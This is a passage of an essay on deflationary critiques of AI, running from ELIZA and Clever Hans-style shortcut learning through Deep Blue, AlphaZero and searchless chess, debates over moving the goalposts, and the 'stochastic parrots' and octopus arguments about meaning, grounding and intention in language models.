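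A reader can produce one of ELIZA's replies by hand. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the keyword is "you", and one of its decomposition rules is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This rule splits the sentence into (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate" and (4) "me". The matching reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). Replacing the 3 with the third part, "hate", gives "What makes you think I hate you".

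The rules would work the same way with any other word in the third position. If the user typed "It seems that you Tuesday me", the rules would produce "What makes you think I Tuesday you".

Even the cleverest reply in Weizenbaum's sample conversation came from a simple rule. After mentioning a boyfriend and then a frightened father, the user types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA's reply is "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ..." Because "Bullies" is not a keyword, the program retrieved an earlier remark and put a stock phrase in front of it, which produced a reply that reads like a therapist's insight.

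Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because therapists can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and so credited it with intelligence it lacked.

### When explaining is explaining away

Weizenbaum opened his paper with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that once someone describes a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He hoped readers would come to see ELIZA this way.

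He was right about ELIZA, but the saying is too general. Every program consists of procedures that a patient reader could follow one at a time. If that were enough to show that a program lacks an ability, it would also show that the mechanical calculator in the reply to Leibniz cannot add.

ELIZA copies the word "hate" from one place to another, but nothing in the program represents hatred the way a wheel's position can represent a number. A complete explanation of its replies doesn't need to include what the word means. Likewise, a complete explanation of Hans's tapping includes the questioner's head movements but not the sum. An explanation explains away an apparent ability when it covers the whole performance, including the mistakes, without appealing to that ability. If it covers only part of the performance, it leaves open how the system does the rest.

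### The ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum was astonished that people who used ELIZA credited it with empathy and a personality, according to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026). Some wanted to be alone with it, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* indicates. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later wrote of the "ELIZA effect", which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defines as people's tendency to think that systems using ordinary language have far more complicated processes and abilities than they do.

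*LLMorphism* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for why people felt understood by ELIZA. For most of history, only people could produce open-ended, relevant language, so anyone who got fluent replies could safely assume they came from a mind. That assumption failed with ELIZA, which produced its replies using a few dozen keywords. Since a program this simple can make people feel understood, that feeling is weak evidence that any other chatbot understands them, and some suspicion of first impressions is reasonable.

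The ELIZA effect describes how users react to a program, so it does not show what a given program lacks. A program that did understand what people meant would also make them feel understood. Language models do not use ELIZA's rules, so those rules cannot explain their replies.

ELIZA is still useful for checking whether a standard is too generous. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assessed it under several views of consciousness, to see whether the views that favour language models would also favour anything that chats. The assessment started from a probability of one in six that ELIZA is conscious. Even under the most generous view, this fell to 3%.

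### A classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for systems that get the right answer from an unintended cue. They also call this shortcut learning, where a shortcut is a rule that works well on the usual test but fails when conditions change.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One used an older statistical method called Fisher vectors, and the other was a deep neural network. They were almost equally good at picking out horses, scoring 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100. To trace each decision back to the picture, the researchers divided the classifier's score among the pixels and displayed the shares as a heatmap.

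The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier it often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the animal, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse.

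Most horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot account for the whole score. In some untagged pictures, the classifier relied on the wooden hurdles used in riding competitions, and in others on the horse and rider. It recognised boats largely by the water below them and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

A critic who had dismissed both classifiers as cue-readers would have been mostly wrong about how the network recognised horses. But the network did use a shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had made pictures square by repeating the border pixels, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips this produced.

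### Word overlap and the HANS test

In the late 2010s, researchers often tested how well a program understood language by asking it whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI, a standard test of this kind.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first were answering yes whenever the first contained all the words of the second. The training data encouraged this shortcut, with 2,158 examples supporting it and only 261 contradicting it. They used templates to write 30,000 new sentence pairs with heavy word overlap and named the collection HANS. The second sentence follows from the first in half the pairs. For instance, "The doctor paid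 the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

BERT was right 95–99% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not follow, BERT was right only 4–16% of the time, though guessing would have given 50%. When the second sentence swapped who did what to whom, BERT scored zero. McCoy and colleagues also tested people, to check that the sentences were not just confusing. Crowd workers got 76% overall and did equally well on both kinds of case, so their errors did not come from overlap. Linguists got 97%.

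The researchers then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built from the same templates, and it made almost no errors on HANS. It may partly have learned the templates, because it still failed on some types of sentence that the researchers had left out of the extra training. But its accuracy on misleading cases also rose from 28% to 73% on short comparisons from a different test. The deflation was therefore right about the models people were praising in 2019, but their failures came mostly from their training examples rather than a fixed limit of such networks.

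Later results fit this reading. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT trained in the old way still got only about 10% of the misleading overlap cases right. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) that GPT-4, a much larger model, got all of them right without any examples to guide it. It was less accurate on two subtler kinds of misleading sentence, scoring 73.5% and 80%, while one of the smaller models they tested scored 6% and under 1%.

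### Removing the cue

Many people in 1904 correctly denied that Hans could calculate, but none of them gave others a reason to accept that conclusion, and most were wrong about how he got his answers. Some proposed that he smelled the answer, felt electricity through the ground or picked up "N-rays" from the questioner's brain. Others put it down to "suggestion", which Pfungst complained they never defined.

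Pfungst named a particular cue, so he could predict when the horse would fail and test the prediction by removing the cue. Lapuschkin and McCoy, each with colleagues, worked in the same way, and researchers have since altered mathematics problems for a similar purpose. It also helps to supply the cue where it leads to a wrong answer, because a failure after the cue is removed could have another cause. Blinders might upset a horse, and an edited photograph might confuse a classifier. It is much harder to find another reason why Hans would tap 14 for 3 plus 4, or why a classifier would label a car as a horse when a tag is added to the photograph.

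Such tests mislead when they remove only part of the cue. Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that he needed no visual signal, and a Berlin newspaper reported that he could answer with blinders on.

Language tests have the same problem today. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI, the test on which BERT had done well. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning kept 36–72% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a similar test designed to fool models, they kept only 14–29%. The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prepared 368 new sentence pairs, some in the style of MNLI and others without its giveaways.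 Deleting nouns harmed the performance of all eight language models less on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others. The pattern reversed when the researchers instead deleted small words such as "not", which carry many of the giveaways.

A high score on MNLI is therefore still weak evidence of comprehension, even for models far more capable than BERT. Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model in the study, was an exception to the pattern. With nouns removed, it kept about as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI (38% against 43%), though the researchers tested it on only 400 items from each.

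## Chess programs: "only brute force"

Pfungst had to discover how Hans got his answers, whereas the designers of chess programs mostly published their methods. Critics who called the play "only brute force" therefore usually had their facts right, at least until the late 1990s, but they were more often wrong about what those facts implied.

### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared this forecast with existing programs. One that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus concluded that "no chess program can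 play even amateur chess".

Dreyfus thought that chess players do two things, which he called "zeroing in" and "counting out". Zeroing in means noticing, before any counting, that some part of the board deserves attention. Counting out means working through moves and replies one at a time. Dreyfus quoted a player who, thinking aloud, first remarked that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended and only then started to calculate. The player could hardly have found the rook by running through all the possibilities, since Simon and his colleagues themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board had made the rook stand out.

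Dreyfus argued that digital computers can only count out possibilities one by one, and that in chess the possibilities multiply too fast for this to work. He did not think rules of thumb for skipping unpromising moves would solve the problem. For example, to decide whether a piece is in danger, a program must consider who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is threatened, and some of those judgments depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can avoid this circularity by using crude definitions, but then the program plays crudely. Dreyfus therefore placed chess and go among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. He wrote that significant developments in these activities "must await computers of an entirely different sort".

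In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seymour Papert, the mathematician who had arranged the game, described the resulting quarrel in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's words about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

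Dreyfus was right about that sentence, although even the fact is doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, an earlier student program could beat amateurs by 1962. Dreyfus had told the story of one child who beat one program, but others later credited him with much bolder claims. According to *MacHack Attack*, he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, and a post on the anthropology blog CASTAC says he believed a computer could not beat even a child.

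But Dreyfus had made predictions elsewhere in the report, including that the boundary of what computers could do "is near". Papert argued that if MacHack, which played creditable tournament chess, was not a significant development, then the boundary lay beyond the play of most human beings and was not near. If MacHack was significant, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed within two years. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. This objection proved more important than the game, which was weak evidence of MacHack's strength. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and Greenblatt agreed that he was not a particularly good player.

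### Hofstadter's guess

Simon's deadline passed without a computer champion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He expected a program that strong to have general intelligence and a temperament. If asked for a game, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that play at this level requires the ability to step outside a system and view it from above, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to chess.

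Hofstadter presented this as speculation, but it was a much better prediction than those in most deflationary arguments, because a single machine that could beat the best human chess player and do nothing else would refute it.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, but lost the match. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½.

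Deep Blue combined tree search with an evaluation function. The search generated the legal moves in a position, the opponent's replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. The evaluation function then scored each final position using features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. The program worked backwards from the scores, assuming that each player would pick the best move available.

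Suppose a program playing White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each. After White's first move, the replies lead to positions worth +4 and −9 to White. After the second, they lead to +1 and 0. White cannot count on the +4, because Black will choose the reply that leads to −9. The first move is worth −9 and the second 0, so the program plays the second.

As Dreyfus pointed out, brute force is difficult because the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with search depth. Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position, which gives 30ⁿ sequences for a search n half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn). Six half-moves give 729 million sequences, and twelve give about 5 × 10¹⁷. At 200 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's top speed, a program would need about 84 years to examine that many.

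A program can skip most of this work without losing accuracy. In the example, a program that looked at White's second move first would know that White can get at least 0. It could then drop the other move as soon as it found the reply worth −9, without examining Black's other reply. In the best case, this method reduces the number of final positions to about twice its square root. For twelve half-moves that is 1.5 billion positions, or about seven seconds' work. The work still grows exponentially, as Dreyfus said it would, but a fast enough machine can outplay people before the growth makes deeper search impractical.

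Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited its complex evaluation function, its database of grandmaster games, and "search extensions", which looked further ahead along critical lines of play, as well as its raw speed. The term "brute force" therefore left out a good deal of chess knowledge, but it did describe the main difference from Kasparov, and Simon accepted it. In *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 New York Times story carried by The Spokesman-Review, he admitted that he had not foreseen that brute force would bring computers level with people. He had expected that to take selectivity, a sense of where to look. He and Dreyfus had both assumed that great chess needed something like human selectivity, but they disagreed about whether a computer could have it.

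### What the description implied

"Brute force" was an informative description of Deep Blue because people could tell from it what else to expect of the machine. Deep Blue's method needs exact rules that generate every legal move, a board with nothing hidden, and a formula that scores each position. Few other tasks meet all three requirements, so its skill would not transfer.

Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Davis judged Hofstadter's guess "thoroughly disproved".

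The description also helped predict how chess methods would do at go, which Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster in the 1996 story, suggested as a possible next test. A typical go position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring positions. The techniques that beat Kasparov never produced a program that could challenge the best go players. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on neural networks.

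Many commentators also concluded that no thinking of any kind had taken place. Grandmasters who called one of the machine's games "almost human" had fallen for a "great confidence trick", according to The Independent's *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step*. Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and called it "a hunk of junk".

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed that the machine was unintelligent, but he thought this was because it was narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the more popular reason, that it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the workings of a truly intelligent computer, or of a brain, would look equally blind. Suppose a grandmaster's skill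 comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. We call this insight because the right position "just occurs" to the player, but if a computer did the same thing, we would see it laboriously check all 10,000.

McDermott added that chess masters could read a log of Deep Blue's computations. He wrote that IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs during the match because sharing them would have been like bugging the room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his team. The readability of the logs strongly supports saying that the machine was, in some modest sense, thinking about chess. Nobody can explain Deep Blue's moves without mentioning threats, replies and checkmates, whereas a full explanation of ELIZA's replies need not mention what "hate" means.

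McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. A year earlier, Hofstadter had used the same image to make nearly the opposite point. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, but he now believed that a machine could bypass thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. They hardly disagreed about the machine itself, only about the word "thinking", which Hofstadter used for a process, like flapping, and McDermott for a result, like flight.

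The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, where he rejected the idea that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike what Kasparov did. He described Kasparov's brain as "a massively parallel search engine" with outstanding ways of avoiding unlikely branches, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2007). This overstates the similarity. If one player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move and the other examines 200 million a second, calling them both search engines leaves out most of what needs explaining.

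### Programs that examined fewer positions

DeepMind announced a chess program called AlphaZero in 2017, and David Silver and colleagues published the full results in *Science* a year later. DeepMind gave the program no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It played millions of games against itself, starting with random moves, and used the results to train a neural network. For any position, the network estimates who will win and which moves are worth considering. A search then concentrates on those moves.

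AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. If computers played well because they examine so many positions, we would expect Stockfish to have won.

Critics could still call AlphaZero's training brute force, since it used thousands of specialised processors, and the program did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish. But used this way, the label no longer helps predict what a program can do. Deep Blue's method was useless outside chess, whereas AlphaZero's also produced champion-level programs for go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The skill remained narrow, because each game needed a separately trained network.

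In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search as well. Their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, describes a 270-million-parameter network with the same basic design as a language model. They trained it on 10 million human games in which Stockfish had scored the legal moves in every position, about 15 billion scores in all. The network estimates a score for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest score. It never works through a sequence of replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is typical of grandmasters there.

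Search still contributed to this result, because Stockfish used it to produce the training scores. The network was also much weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2299. But unlike the lookup table Block imagined, it had to generalise from the positions it was trained on, because after the opening, most games soon reach positions that nobody has played before.

The network picks out a promising move from the look of the whole board, without counting out alternatives, which is close to what Dreyfus said digital computers could not do. In 1965 he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks come close to fulfilling that hope, and they run on digital computers. Dreyfus correctly identified an ability that the programs of his day lacked, but he mistook its absence for a limit of the hardware.

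### The AI effect and "justaism"

Hofstadter's change of mind in 1996 is a famous example of the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes become part of other subjects, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The computer scientist Larry Tesler's version is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and Hofstadter included it in the same book as his guess about chess. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether people lower their opinion of an ability when a machine acquires it.

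In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in early 2024, Scott Aaronson used the word "justaism" for the habit of claiming that GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot. He complained that people use such phrases to answer two separate questions at once: whether AI will match human performance and transform the world, and whether it truly thinks. When someone told him that GPT only seems to interpret and seems to learn, he answered that it would then only "seem-to-change" civilisation.

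The other habit is raising the standard after a computer meets it. Aaronson said that people considered chess the summit of human strategic insight until Deep Blue won, then claimed they had always known computers would win at chess and that go was the deeper game. After computers won at go, people asked for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students.

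Aaronson responded by predicting that it is "only a matter of years" before AI built on current methods equals or beats the best human performance in every contest that meets three conditions: its rules are suitably objective, nobody designed it specifically to tell people from machines, and an AI can have suitably many examples of play. He called this prediction falsifiable, while admitting to "several weasel phrases". The weakest is "a matter of years", because without a deadline, AI's failure to match humans so far can never refute the prediction. He also limited the prediction to objective contests, which may not include everything people care about.

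Aaronson did set a deadline in his bet with Davis, staking $100 that AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2026. At the time, GPT-4, then the leading model, still struggled with Olympiad problems. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that Google DeepMind's model had earned 35 of the 42 points, "a gold medal score". The companies ran the models themselves, outside the official competition, and Scientific American called the medals unofficial. That might have mattered if the bet had required official medals, but Aaronson won on the terms he gave.

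### When it is fair to move the goalposts

Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* pointed out that the best models "still can't beat an extremely smart teenager". Some contestants had indeed scored higher, but this comparison replaced the question people had been asking, whether AI could win gold, with a harder one. It was also a poor guide to the pace of progress. The same article noted that Google's AI had earned only a silver medal the year before. Sixteen months after the contest, Lean's checking programs accepted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

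Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) made a better case for being unimpressed. Before the contest, Epoch, a research group, had published its view of what the results might reveal. Afterwards it argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had managed. The medals were therefore little evidence of recent progress. The argument also implies that AI had reached roughly gold-medal level before the contest, so it doesn't show that the models are weaker than a gold medal suggests.

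Anyone who accuses critics of moving the goalposts should be able to show what standard those critics had set before. Aaronson's history of chess, go and mathematics describes the public as a whole, and the people who trusted one test may not be the people who demanded the next. Davis recalled finding Hofstadter's guess far-fetched as early as 1979, so he wasn't changing his standard when he called Deep Blue narrow. Nor was Searle, who had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind. The ten-year-old child in the stories about Dreyfus is a standard that his opponents attributed to him.

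Even someone who does abandon a test after a machine passes it may be right to do so. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence because people who play it well can also plan, learn and explain themselves. Deep Blue showed that a machine can have some of these abilities without the others. Anyone who still accepted the test in 1997 would have had to conclude that a computer unable to explain what checkmate is had general intelligence. The test measured less than people had thought, and they could only find this out by seeing a machine pass it.

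This defence works only for critics who admit that they expected something else and can explain how the machine passed without the ability in question. They should also say what would change their minds next time. Hofstadter did fairly well by this standard. In 1996 he said that he had been wrong about chess, and he named music and literature as arts that still required a soul. His reaction to Deep Blue, as he explained it in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, was "so what?", because its victory revealed nothing about how people play chess. But in a 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached: first Kasparov's defeat, then go, translation and "even writing poetry". He said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

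A commentator on Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov wrote in the Washington Examiner that brute-force calculation "is not artificial intelligence", a term he reserved for attempts to make machines imitate human thinking. He was right that such attempts had done badly at chess. But his definition would exclude even a machine that won every game by calculation, so his verdict did not depend on how well Deep Blue played.

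Enthusiasts change the standard for progress too, usually by lowering it. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon.

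## Language models as "stochastic parrots"

People could infer from "brute force" what else to expect of Deep Blue. "Stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), the best-known dismissive phrase for language models, is much less informative. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined it with three co-authors in 2021. The phrase rests on an argument she had published a year earlier with the computational linguist Alexander Koller.

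### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), whose title refers to natural language understanding, Bender and Koller argued that no system could learn what words mean from text alone. They used "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey by it. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a window closed, and a listener who understands the remark gets from e to i. The argument has four steps:

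1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. A model trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning.

They illustrated it with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

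The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but its vague praise satisfies her. Then an angry bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with real bears and sticks.

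Unlike Searle with his Chinese Room, Bender and Koller made a prediction that could turn out wrong. They also denied that more text would help, since the octopus in their thought experiment can listen for as long as it likes.

Bender and Koller's prediction has held up badly. Any leading chatbot now gives sensible advice to someone who faces a bear with only a few sticks. The comparison is imperfect because developers also train chatbots on pictures and human feedback, and because the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus in the thought experiment had overheard only two people. But Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant, so they cannot attribute the success to the size of the web. If the models learned to give this advice mainly from text, then either they learned some meaning from it or a useful answer never required meaning. A defender can choose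 the second explanation and keep the argument, but must then accept that the bear attack was never a test of understanding, and it is hard to think of another conversation that would be.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". They denied that its text rests on an intent to communicate, "any model of the world" or a model of the reader's state of mind. In their view, readers supply the meaning. People who read text in a language they know automatically imagine a person behind it who wants to tell them something, even when nobody is there.

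"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also cites experimental evidence that models did much worse when researchers removed giveaway cues from comprehension tests, as BERT did on the HANS sentences. This is a robustness argument, and better models can overcome it, as GPT-4 later did. The paper's argument about form and meaning is an origin argument, so no test score affects it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defined the term in a few lines of its fourteen pages, and most of the rest concerned other dangers. It cited an estimate that one experiment in designing and training a language network had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than fifty times an average person's annual emissions. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building such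 models for Dhivehi, the local language. It also argued that web text overrepresents the views of dominant groups, and that developers were collecting far more of it than anyone could document.

They also worried about fluent text that nobody is accountable for. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The authors feared that a longer mistranslation in fluent prose would give readers even less reason to suspect a mistake.

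These concerns would be just as serious if language models understood every word, since a model's energy use, for example, does not depend on understanding. Only the authors' worry about wasted research depends heavily on the argument about meaning. They doubted that work on large language models was bringing general language understanding any closer, and asked whether researchers had been "led down the garden path". The authors were too pessimistic if understanding means handling new problems, but if it means what Bender and Koller meant, no benchmark could show whether researchers were getting closer.

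### How much of the world is in text

Some critics of the octopus argument reject its definition of meaning. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a word's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. People understand the term "perpetual-motion machine", for example, through its connections with energy, friction and failed inventors, even though no such machine exists. Text contains many such connections, and Piantadosi and Hill concluded that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They added that researchers have to examine a model's internal states to settle the matter, because conceptual roles depend on how those states relate to one another and can't be determined from the model's training data or training task alone.

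That works better for "perpetual-motion machine" than for "bear". A person who knew every connection between "bear" and other words but could not recognise a bear would lack something most speakers have.

Anders Søgaard accepted that reference matters but denied that it is missing from text. In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), he argued that words occur together in statistically similar patterns across languages, and that these patterns resemble the relations among things in images, because people everywhere write about the same world. He argued that this shared structure is enough, in principle, to work out what the words refer to.

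A table of distances shows how this could work. Suppose the distance from city A to city B is 344 kilometres, from B to C 878, and from A to C about 930. Someone with an atlas could guess that A is London, B is Paris and C is Berlin. Three distances might also fit other cities, but a table of distances among thirty cities would leave almost no doubt, even without names or pictures. Similarly, the relations among thousands of words may match the relations among the things they stand for far better than they match anything else.

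Søgaard's argument shows that text carries far more information about the world than Bender and Koller's third step suggests, since one side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other if both have the same structure. But to establish what the words refer to, someone still has to compare them with something other than text, and the octopus has only text. A small amount of other data might then help a lot, because the model would already have learned the structure and the data would only have to link a few points in it to the world.

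### Pictures, ratings and results

Many models now train on images paired with text. Bender and Koller had allowed for this, writing that a system could learn some meaning from data that connect linguistic forms with something else, to the extent that the data capture what speakers intend.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière doubted that pictures are the key to grounding, the usual word for whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about. They asked what could ground the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models compute with. They separated five things that people mean by grounding, including links to the senses and to other speakers, and argued that reference is the central one. On the theory they favour, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and exists because it carries that information.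 For example, the metal strip in an old thermostat carries information about the room's temperature, and the maker put it there for that reason.

By this standard, training on human preferences can ground a model. If raters prefer answers that name the correct capital of a country, training strengthens internal states that track which city is the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that next-word prediction alone might also ground a model in limited domains. They concluded that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A camera only supplies more numbers unless something in the system's history gives those numbers the function of tracking the world.

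One weakness of the theory is that raters reward what they believe to be true. When their opinions differ from the facts, some of the resulting states may track the opinions, and the theory seems to imply that those states represent the opinions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids this problem, because a computer can check the answers without relying on anyone's opinion. For mathematics and programming, the second step of the octopus argument therefore no longer describes how developers train the leading models, though no comparable reward connects the word "bear" to bears.

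The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) went through the 2021 definition sentence by sentence and largely defends it, but he too sees a problem. He found it hardest to accept that language models have no model of the reader's mind, because a whole industry tunes them to suit an imagined reader. He thinks giving models tools changes little about meaning, because a model that looks up a timetable can say whether a train has left but still receives that information as text, like any other prompt. Yet a passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train only from text. If the passenger understands and the model does not, the difference must come from what each already had before reading, not from how the information arrived.

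### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. This is a stronger defence because it does not rely on a model's lack of contact with the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask readers to imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention, rather than her listeners' understanding, seems to have determined what "bat" meant. On their view, it is enough that one of Sita's two concepts of a bat, and not the other, explains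 why she spoke, even if she had no conscious plan.

Part of the paper is a response to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argued in 2024 that a model's words refer to things because the words come from people who used them that way. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she had never heard of him before. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him, and language models learn names from the same community.

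Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word also requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. A general intention to talk as others do would not determine which kind of bat the word refers to, because the community uses it for both.

Their case against models' having intentions is weaker. They point out that a model turns "bat" into the same vector whichever kind is meant, but this is true only at the input. Each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "bat" after a sentence about caves differs from the one after a sentence about cricket, and this affects what the model writes next. They also argue that a system trained to predict tokens could intend, at most, to predict tokens, but a training task does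 not determine what the trained system contains. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people intend many other things.

Their third reason is that a program picks each token partly at random, so a model may contradict itself from one run to the next. A developer can turn the randomness off without changing the network, and it would be strange if doing so gave the model intentions.

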